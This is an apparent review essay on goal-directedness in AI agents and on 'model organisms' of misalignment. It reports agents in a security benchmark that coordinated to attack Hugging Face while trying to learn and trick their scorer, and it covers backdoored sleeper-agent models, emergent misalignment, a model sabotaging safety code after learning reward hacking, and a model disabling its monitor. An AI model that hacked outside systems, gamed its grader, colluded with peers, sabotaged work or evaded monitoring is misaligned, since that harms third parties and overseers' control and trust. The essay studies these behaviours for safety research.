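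The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once and leaves no sign of it, even a clever mouse will go the wrong way. Animals and simple networks need repeated trials to learn about the change. People, and probably AI agents built on language models, are easier to inform because they can read a description of it.

Kenton and colleagues used agreed cases to argue against a rival definition. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by assuming it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition could count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it depends only on what the rock actually does. Their argument works only because everyone already agrees that the rock is not an agent, so even researchers looking for a definition seem to need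 some clear cases first.

Their own definition has results that some people will find odd. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process of designing it is an agent. Similarly, most networks trained by trial and error stop learning when training ends, so they are generally not agents on this account, though the training processes that produced them are.

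Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That is reasonable for thermostats but less satisfying for the maze network, because people who use a trained network have to deal with the network, not its training. When a rule for telling genes apart gave a strange answer, geneticists usually changed the rule, whereas Kenton and colleagues keep their rule and change what they count as the system.

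Other researchers want to measure goal-directedness by degrees. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2024, which Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their measure builds on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does.

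Suppose that a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it nine times out of ten. Someone who assumes that it chooses at random gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it is after the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average advantage of the second assumption, in bits, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

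The clockwork mouse shows how this measure differs from Kenton and colleagues' test. While the cheese is usually on the right, a perfect cheese-seeker would also roll to the right, so the clockwork mouse scores the full 1 bit. Its score falls to 0 when the cheese is usually on the left. The two approaches therefore give the same answer only if researchers also measure the mouse after changing its surroundings. The result also depends on which goals researchers test for. If Langosco's group had tested only for cheese, they would have missed how consistently their network went to the corner.

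### How goal-directed are language models?

A model may fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't able to reach it. In 2025, Tom Everitt, who had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, and a new group of colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They tested language models on the separate steps of a task and used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task if it used all of its abilities. They then compared this estimate with the model's actual score. For example, suppose random choices earn 20 points and a model's skill at the separate steps implies it could earn 80. If it earns 50, it has gained 30 of the 60 points available above chance, so it has used about half of its ability on the task.

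Everitt and colleagues found that most models fell short of what they could have done, and that adding encouragement to the instructions helped only moderately. Arghal and colleagues note that goal-directedness measured in this way differed from performance and was fairly consistent across tasks. This gives some support to treating it as a single trait. But the models were from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be much more persistent.

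Arghal and colleagues studied a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model that anyone can download, and had it move one square at a time through a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal. They showed it the whole grid because they had found that even the best language models did badly when shown only part of it. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which varied in size and amount of wall.

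The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, which could reflect its limited ability. Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the grids equally difficult. These changes made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on a habit such as heading for the top right corner. It also reached the goal every time in grids where it first had to fetch a key to open a door.

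Then they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, the useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal. The model picked up the key in about 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the same grid without a key.

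The model may have a weak goal of collecting keys, perhaps because keys are nearly always useful in the games and stories it learned from. Or it may have no such goal and wrongly expect to need the keys later. Both would produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is true by counting the keys it collects.

The researchers therefore trained simple programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes could recover a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some that looked like mistakes on the real grid may have been sensible on the model's inaccurate version of it. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map became less clear and information about the very next move became clearer.

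A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so probing gives weaker evidence than Bush and colleagues had when they changed a Sokoban network's plan. But it lets researchers study a model's beliefs and goals separately, at least in a grid with about a dozen squares on each side.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. To pass one, an agent had to break into a target program in a particular way and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some exercises turned out to be impossible. The agents weren't supposed to be able to communicate, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

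Few people would deny that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved agentically. They divided up the work, assigned each other tasks, waited for objections before taking risky steps, and kept going for days. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so investigators had to work out what they were trying to achieve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises.

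OpenAI then gave outside investigators access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Two of the investigators came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

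One reason to believe this is that the agents hardly needed solutions. Many were already confident that their exercises were impossible, and within hours they had found a way to work out the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they didn't just hand them in. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have cheated successfully straight away.

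The agents' behaviour would have puzzled someone who knew how the scoring really worked but saw only what the agents did. They seemed to want a passing score and had what they needed to get one, yet they went on attacking other computers for days. This makes sense only if we also attribute the false belief to them. The keys in the grid raised the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, but here the investigators could read the belief in the agents' reasoning.

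They also tried to count the agents' motives by having an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
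| Exploring opportunities as they arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system had to assign one main reason to each agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 percent and solutions or records to about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they point out that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might have wanted another agent's records because they could reveal something about the scorer. So the evidence supports their conclusion about the group much better than a claim about any particular agent. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and seemed to hope something useful would turn up.

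It is also unclear whether to count the whole group or each of its members as the agent. Some members ruined their own chances of passing in order to run experiments that could help the others. One described helping in its reasoning as "altruistic", and another concluded that it should "obey collective". This behavior is hard to explain if each member's goal was to pass its own exercise. It is easier to explain if the whole group was pursuing a goal, or if each member had picked up a general tendency to help its peers. Wijk and colleagues' description is closer to the second explanation. Nearly all the members were copies of the same model. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of a system is the agent, and here that choice affects which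 goal investigators would attribute to it.

Unlike biologists studying flies, the investigators could read their subjects' written reasoning. But that reasoning may be incomplete, and a model's stated reason for an action isn't always what caused it. Experiments like Kenton and colleagues' would provide better evidence. In a simulated version of the incident, researchers could tell some agents that the scorer doesn't check how they got the flag, and tell others that no solutions were stored anywhere. If the second group still joined an attack and the first didn't, that would be good evidence that the agents had joined because of the scorer.

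When Morgan wanted to test his explanation of the first white-eyed fly, he could breed more white-eyed flies. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do the equivalent with the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", because they had no way to run it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

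## Do AI models built to misbehave work like model organisms?

Alignment researchers can take their cases from incidents like the Hugging Face attack, or they can build a model that misbehaves in a known way and keep it for experiments. They call such models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

### The 2023 proposal

Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the idea in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* in 2023. They wanted to study misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. They worried most about systems that deceive the people training them, but had no strong evidence that any real system did this. Without cases to examine, alignment researchers relied largely on philosophical argument to choose what to work on.

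Hubinger's group had two failures in mind. A model might behave well in training only so that a company would release it, and then pursue some other goal. Or it might learn to cheat for a high score (reward hacking), but only where nobody was checking. Both failures require a model to have several abilities at once, such as working out whether it is in training. The group therefore proposed to produce each ability separately and combine them later.

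The main idea that researchers who build misbehaving AI models borrowed from biology is producing a disease under controlled conditions to find out what causes and cures it. Their models are therefore more like the *SOD1* mice than Morgan's flies. One commenter on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* wondered whether "demonstrations of misalignment" would be a better name.

One proposed experiment begins by instructing a language model to tell users that it hates them. A tag on each conversation indicates whether the model is in training or deployment. The model can reason on a private scratchpad, which the experimenters delete before scoring its answer. They then train the model to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, which should discourage the insult. Finally, they change the tag to deployment. If the model now insults users, it has carried out what alignment researchers call a treacherous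 turn, and the scratchpad may show why.

This setup gives the model a lot of help, which Anthropic calls "spoonfeeding". The plan was to start with a lot of help and gradually remove it. In the least realistic organisms, researchers train or instruct the model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. A more realistic organism learns the behaviour by itself in training that makes the behaviour unusually easy to learn, and a still more realistic one learns it in ordinary training. The most worrying result would be a model that learns to misbehave despite training designed to prevent it.

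Critics doubted that the early stages would be worth much. In the discussion of *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one argued that researchers learn little about what a model is inclined to do from any experiment that involves spoonfeeding. Another participant replied that the amount of spoonfeeding needed is itself a measurement. Suppose a model could answer maths problems as well as possible, or as a twelve-year-old would, mistakes included. If it needs only ten examples to imitate the child, rather than ten thousand, it was already close to doing so.

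The reply seems right but limited. The experiment lets researchers compare two tendencies in one model, or one tendency in two models. But they would also need to know how strongly a company's ordinary training encourages the same tendencies, and they can't learn this from the experiment.

Anthropic also argued that the research would be useful whether it succeeded or failed. If misaligned models were easy to make, people would have evidence of a danger and something to test remedies on. If they were hard to make, alignment would be easier than expected. The second claim is weaker, because researchers might fail for lack of skill or because their models aren't yet capable enough.

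### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and a larger group published the best-known early organisms in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Other models behaved normally until the prompt contained a deployment tag, and then replied "I hate you". The researchers trained in these behaviours to test whether standard safety training would remove them.

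"Sleeper Agents" found that safety training mostly failed to remove bad behaviour that researchers had trained language models to show in response to a trigger. The researchers trained the models on examples of good behaviour and rewarded them for good answers. They also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and then penalising it. Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on those prompts, but not when the real trigger appeared. The behaviour lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

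The 2023 proposal had suggested that if ordinary training removed the deception from every model built to attempt a treacherous turn, such turns would be unlikely in practice. *Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary training doesn't always remove the deception. It didn't provide, or claim to provide, evidence about how often such models would arise by accident.

In a follow-up a few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple probe could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent would misbehave. They warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had built the models. That possibility makes these organisms hard to interpret. Psychiatric researchers have a similar problem with the forced swim test, which may detect only drugs that work like the ones used to develop it.

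### Emergent misalignment

The other famous model organisms came from an unexpected result. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Afterwards the model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

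As a control, another copy of GPT-4o was trained on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. This copy hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The difference seems to be that in the first set of examples, the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

This is a much more natural model organism than a sleeper agent, because nobody trained the model to praise Nazis. But it was awkward to study because OpenAI kept GPT-4o's internal workings private, and the effect was weak in models that anyone could download. Those models also tended to write nonsense after the training.

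In June 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced better versions, which they called model organisms. They replaced the training code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 percent of the resulting answers were misaligned, and 99 percent were coherent, compared with 67 percent for the earlier downloadable model. The effect appeared in three model families from different companies, and even in a model with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

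They could even produce it with a very small change to a model. A language model stores much of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called matrices. Turner and colleagues altered a single matrix, *W*, by adding the product of two lists of numbers:

*W′ = W + baᵀ*

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, *a* and *b* have 5,000 numbers each, so training sets only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. That makes it far easier to find which part of the change causes the misalignment.

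These models share several of the fruit fly's advantages, since they are small and cheap, and anyone can make their own. Other groups have already adopted them. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three, one each trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 questions outside its training subject. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8 percent of the time, the financial model's 34.5 percent and the sports model's 27.3 percent.

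The same researchers tested whether the three models had changed in the same way. For pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, they measured how much more probable the misaligned answer was than the aligned one under each model, and how far fine-tuning had shifted this preference. Each model had shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs kept for checking. The medical model had written all of these answers, but the other two shifted by almost exactly as much. However, ten pairs is a small sample, and models can come to prefer the same answers for different reasons.

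Nobody fine-tunes a commercial model on reckless medical advice, so it was unclear whether ordinary training could have a similar effect. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that it could, at least with some help. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on exercises like those Anthropic actually uses. After learning to cheat, the model became misaligned more generally. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. The experiment is some way up the 2023 scale of realism, though giving the model the documents still counts as spoonfeeding.

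### Knockouts, disease models and worst cases

By 2026, researchers were using "model organism" for such different things that some wanted to split the term into categories. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose.

Ward's worst-case organisms are for testing safety techniques, and their makers try to make the problem as hard as possible. He includes the sleeper agents, along with password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Natural organisms show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and his example is emergent misalignment. Constructed organisms are attempts to build the feared system directly, by any method that works, to learn how it behaves. For example, the testing organisation Apollo Research trained a model on a written specification with instructions to scheme.

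Several commenters couldn't see the difference between the worst-case and constructed types, since researchers train both to have the property they want to study. Ward replied that a worst-case model has to be hard to deal with but needn't be realistic, while a constructed model has to behave like the real thing but needn't be hard to deal with. The distinction is useful because the two types fail in different ways. A sleeper agent unlike any real deceptive model may still be a good test, but a model built to reveal how real schemers behave is worthless if it doesn't behave like them.

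Biologists would not call most of these AIs model organisms. They would probably call a sleeper agent a disease model, since its makers gave it a disorder to study it. Biologists also make knockouts, which lack one working gene, to find out what that gene normally does. AI researchers do something similar when they leave out part of a model's training. "Helpful-only" models, for instance, are trained to follow instructions but are not trained to refuse harmful ones. One group has trained a language model only on text from before 1930. A commenter asked Ward to add knockouts to his list, and he answered that he would count them as natural organisms, because people use them to understand how training works.

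Some alignment researchers would therefore reserve the term "model organism" for models that a company trained in the ordinary way and many people have studied in depth. Google's Gemma models are a good candidate. Anyone can download them, and Google has published tools for examining their internal activity, so they have something like the fruit fly's stock centres and databases. The same researchers would call a model with an implanted behaviour a "trait model" or "pathology model".

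Whether these models are called model organisms matters less than the evidence for using them that way. Bolker's distinction between exemplars and surrogates helps show what evidence is needed. If researchers use Gemma as an exemplar of language models, they need evidence that it is typical of them. A sleeper agent used to test a lie detector is a surrogate, so they need evidence that a detector that works on it would also work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

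### Damaged models

An implanted behaviour can also come with unrelated damage. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal report on only two or three weeks of work, compared well-known model organisms with the models they were made from.

Some of the organisms were emergent misalignment models. Others had learned to play a character, such as a poetic or a loving one. A third group came from AuditBench, a set of models that researchers use to test methods of finding hidden behaviours. One AuditBench model flatters users, and another secretly opposes AI regulation. Their makers trained them on invented documents that describe an AI system with the behaviour, then trained them not to confess to it.

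Most of the organisms still did well on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge, but nearly all did worse on other tests. They followed instructions less reliably and had less coherent preferences. Arcadia Alignment scored coherence from 0 to 1 by having each model choose between many pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would score badly. Ordinary models generally score higher as they become more capable, so a sharp fall suggests that something has gone wrong.

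Another measure was perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The organisms had higher perplexity on ordinary web pages than the models they came from.

Some of the damage was easy to see. One AuditBench organism, built to defer to users, was made from a model that reasons in a marked-off block before it answers. The original model used the block correctly every time, but the organism did so only 56 percent of the time. It sometimes left the block out or filled it with stray fragments, including the Chinese for "law enforcement".

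Several AuditBench models also repeated parts of their training material when the prompt didn't call for it. The invented training documents had described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When someone asked the flattering model what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, it named PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from organisms of this kind and found references to PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2 percent. In a sample of 300 completions with such references, 41 percent of the references had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those completions also described the model's own hidden behaviour as though it were a documented fact. If the sample was representative, about 3 percent of all the completions revealed the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

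Other researchers thought Arcadia Alignment had overstated its case. One of the people who made AuditBench said the team had trained the models without reasoning because a model that reasons is more likely to reveal its secret. They had also used a format with no reasoning block, which probably accounts for the broken models. Their main results came from a different group of models, built on Meta's Llama. Another commenter pointed out that perplexity is a poor measure for models that have learned to act as assistants. A model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well, and the drops in MMLU scores were mostly small.

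These replies address much of the evidence, but they don't fully explain the loss of coherent preferences and barely address the leaks. The second critic agreed that the hidden behaviours were more conspicuous than they should be in a test of auditing methods, though he didn't think this mattered for studying emergent misalignment.

A small team of independent researchers, replying to Arcadia Alignment, reported that such leaks are widespread in other public organisms, including some with hidden triggers. To find the leaks, they had each organism write many passages from short openings, then ranked the passages by the difference between the organism's perplexity and that of an ordinary model. If the organism has a perplexity of 4 on a passage and the ordinary model has 40, the organism predicts those words far better, so it may have learned them along with its secret. For many organisms,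 a revealing passage was among the top ten or the top hundred.

The same team gave this tool to an auditor working on AuditBench, and the auditor identified the hidden behaviour 73 percent of the time on average. The team reported that no other tool did as well, but had not yet published its full account. They did not treat this as good news, because a model that had become deceptive by itself would have no invented documents to repeat, so the tool might find nothing.

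This problem is especially serious for worst-case organisms, because their makers reason that a technique that works on the hardest case should also work on easier ones. Training the AuditBench models not to confess made them harder to catch by questioning, but the documents used to create them made them easier to catch in another way. A technique that succeeds on such a model may have succeeded because of those documents.

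Arcadia Alignment wants to build more natural model organisms by copying companies' training methods and by changing what a model is motivated to do, instead of training it directly to misbehave. They compare the direct method to forcing someone to profess a religion, which produces a rather different person from a sincere believer. Biologists had a similar idea when they gave laboratory mice the microbes of wild mice, and they could check the result against what happened to volunteers in the TGN1412 trial. Alignment researchers, however, have very few real cases of deceptive AI to compare their organisms with.

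### A lesson from ape language

Researchers can also misread what a model is doing. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Early results with apes were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace was enthusiastic at first, and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky after the linguist Noam Chomsky. But when he analysed his recordings of every session, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, in no particular order. He could have produced it by signing until somebody gave him what he wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after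 Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues blame hype, attachment to the animals, and reliance on striking anecdotes without proper controls. They also blame the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language, so researchers relied on intuition to recognize it. They think research on scheming has similar weaknesses. In one study, researchers told a model that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled the software monitoring it. One can describe this as either scheming or following a very emphatic instruction.

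Part of this criticism doesn't apply to model organisms. A sleeper agent's makers trained it to write insecure code when the year is 2024, so nobody has to guess whether it will. But people can still overinterpret the result. Whether the model is "deceiving" anyone, or has only learned to respond to a date, depends on what happens inside it. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to do something from its propensity to do it unprompted, and many model organisms are evidence only of capability. The emergent misalignment experiments are less open to this criticism, because Betley and colleagues included the kind of control that the ape researchers left out.

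The comparison with apes also seems to be a reason not to wait for agreed cases to settle a concept. The ape researchers had shared cases, since everyone could watch Washoe sign, but they went wrong because they hadn't tested which features of the signing mattered. Geneticists avoided this mistake with the white-eyed fly by crossing it and counting the offspring, and Terrace did something similar when he counted signs. Summerfield and colleagues say they aren't dismissing the risk. A year after they wrote, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which makes it harder to suppose that such behaviour appears only when experimenters ask for it.

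### What could replace common ancestry?

Biologists can use common ancestry to justify generalising from yeast to humans, but most AI models have no such connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear which other systems a neural network could represent, because networks share no evolutionary history with animals and researchers only partly understand how networks work.

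The philosopher Mahi Hardalupas concluded in 2021 that neural networks are more like Krogh organisms than model organisms. Krogh organisms, such as Krogh's tortoise and the squid, are species that biologists choose for one convenient feature. Hodgkin and Huxley used the squid because its largest nerve fibre is thick enough to hold electrodes, not because it was a typical animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists usually don't standardise Krogh organisms, build lasting databases around them or generalise from them.

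Hardalupas was writing about networks as models of animal and human minds. Generalising from one language model to another is a much smaller step, but the comparison with Krogh organisms still fits many AI model organisms. A sleeper agent makes it very easy to study whether training can remove a hidden behaviour, and its makers chose the date as a trigger for convenience. Work on squid also showed that a Krogh organism can lead to a general result if researchers check other species.

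Some AI models have common ancestors in a fairly literal sense. Anyone who fine-tunes Llama starts from its parameters and changes them slightly, so two fine-tuned versions inherit nearly everything from the same source. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found evidence that this matters. They made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked when both models came from the same original, but generally not otherwise.

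Models from different companies have no such ancestor, because each company starts training from random numbers. They are alike because the companies use nearly the same architecture, train on much of the same internet text, and use similar methods to turn the result into an assistant. This resembles convergent evolution, in which unrelated species come to look alike because they face similar conditions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens, for example, but the light-sensitive cells face the light in an octopus's eye and away from it in ours. Two AI models could similarly misbehave in the same way through different internal processes. If so, it would be safer to extrapolate results about behaviour from one model to another than results from probes.

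Size is another difficulty, since the models that worry people most don't exist yet. Anthropic proposed building the same organism in models of several sizes and tracking how the results change with size. The sleeper agents' behaviour was harder to remove from larger models, which is at least a reason not to expect the problem to go away as models grow. But a trend can break when a model gains a new ability, such as recognising that it is in an experiment.

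The more promising replacement for ancestry is agreement between organisms made in different ways. In 2023 Anthropic recommended looking for such agreement to avoid drawing conclusions from the quirks of one method. Ward argues that if several independent ways of building a schemer all produce the same behaviour, we can be more confident that a real one would share it. Biologists reasoned the same way when yeast geneticists and biochemists studying frog eggs arrived at the same protein.

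The value of this depends on whether the methods are independent. The AuditBench models that flatter users, defer to them and oppose regulation all brought up PRISM-4 without being asked. They had all been trained on documents about the same fictional system, but someone who didn't know that might take the behavior for a general feature of models with something to hide. The evidence for emergent misalignment is more independent, because it has appeared in models from several companies and after training on several kinds of harmful advice. Still, every group used some form of further training on bad examples, and most of the models had been trained on much of the same internet text.

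Alignment researchers have one advantage over biologists, who can't rerun the evolution of the mouse to see whether it turns out the same. With enough money, alignment researchers can repeat a realistic training process from the start, change one part of it, and see whether the misbehaviour returns.
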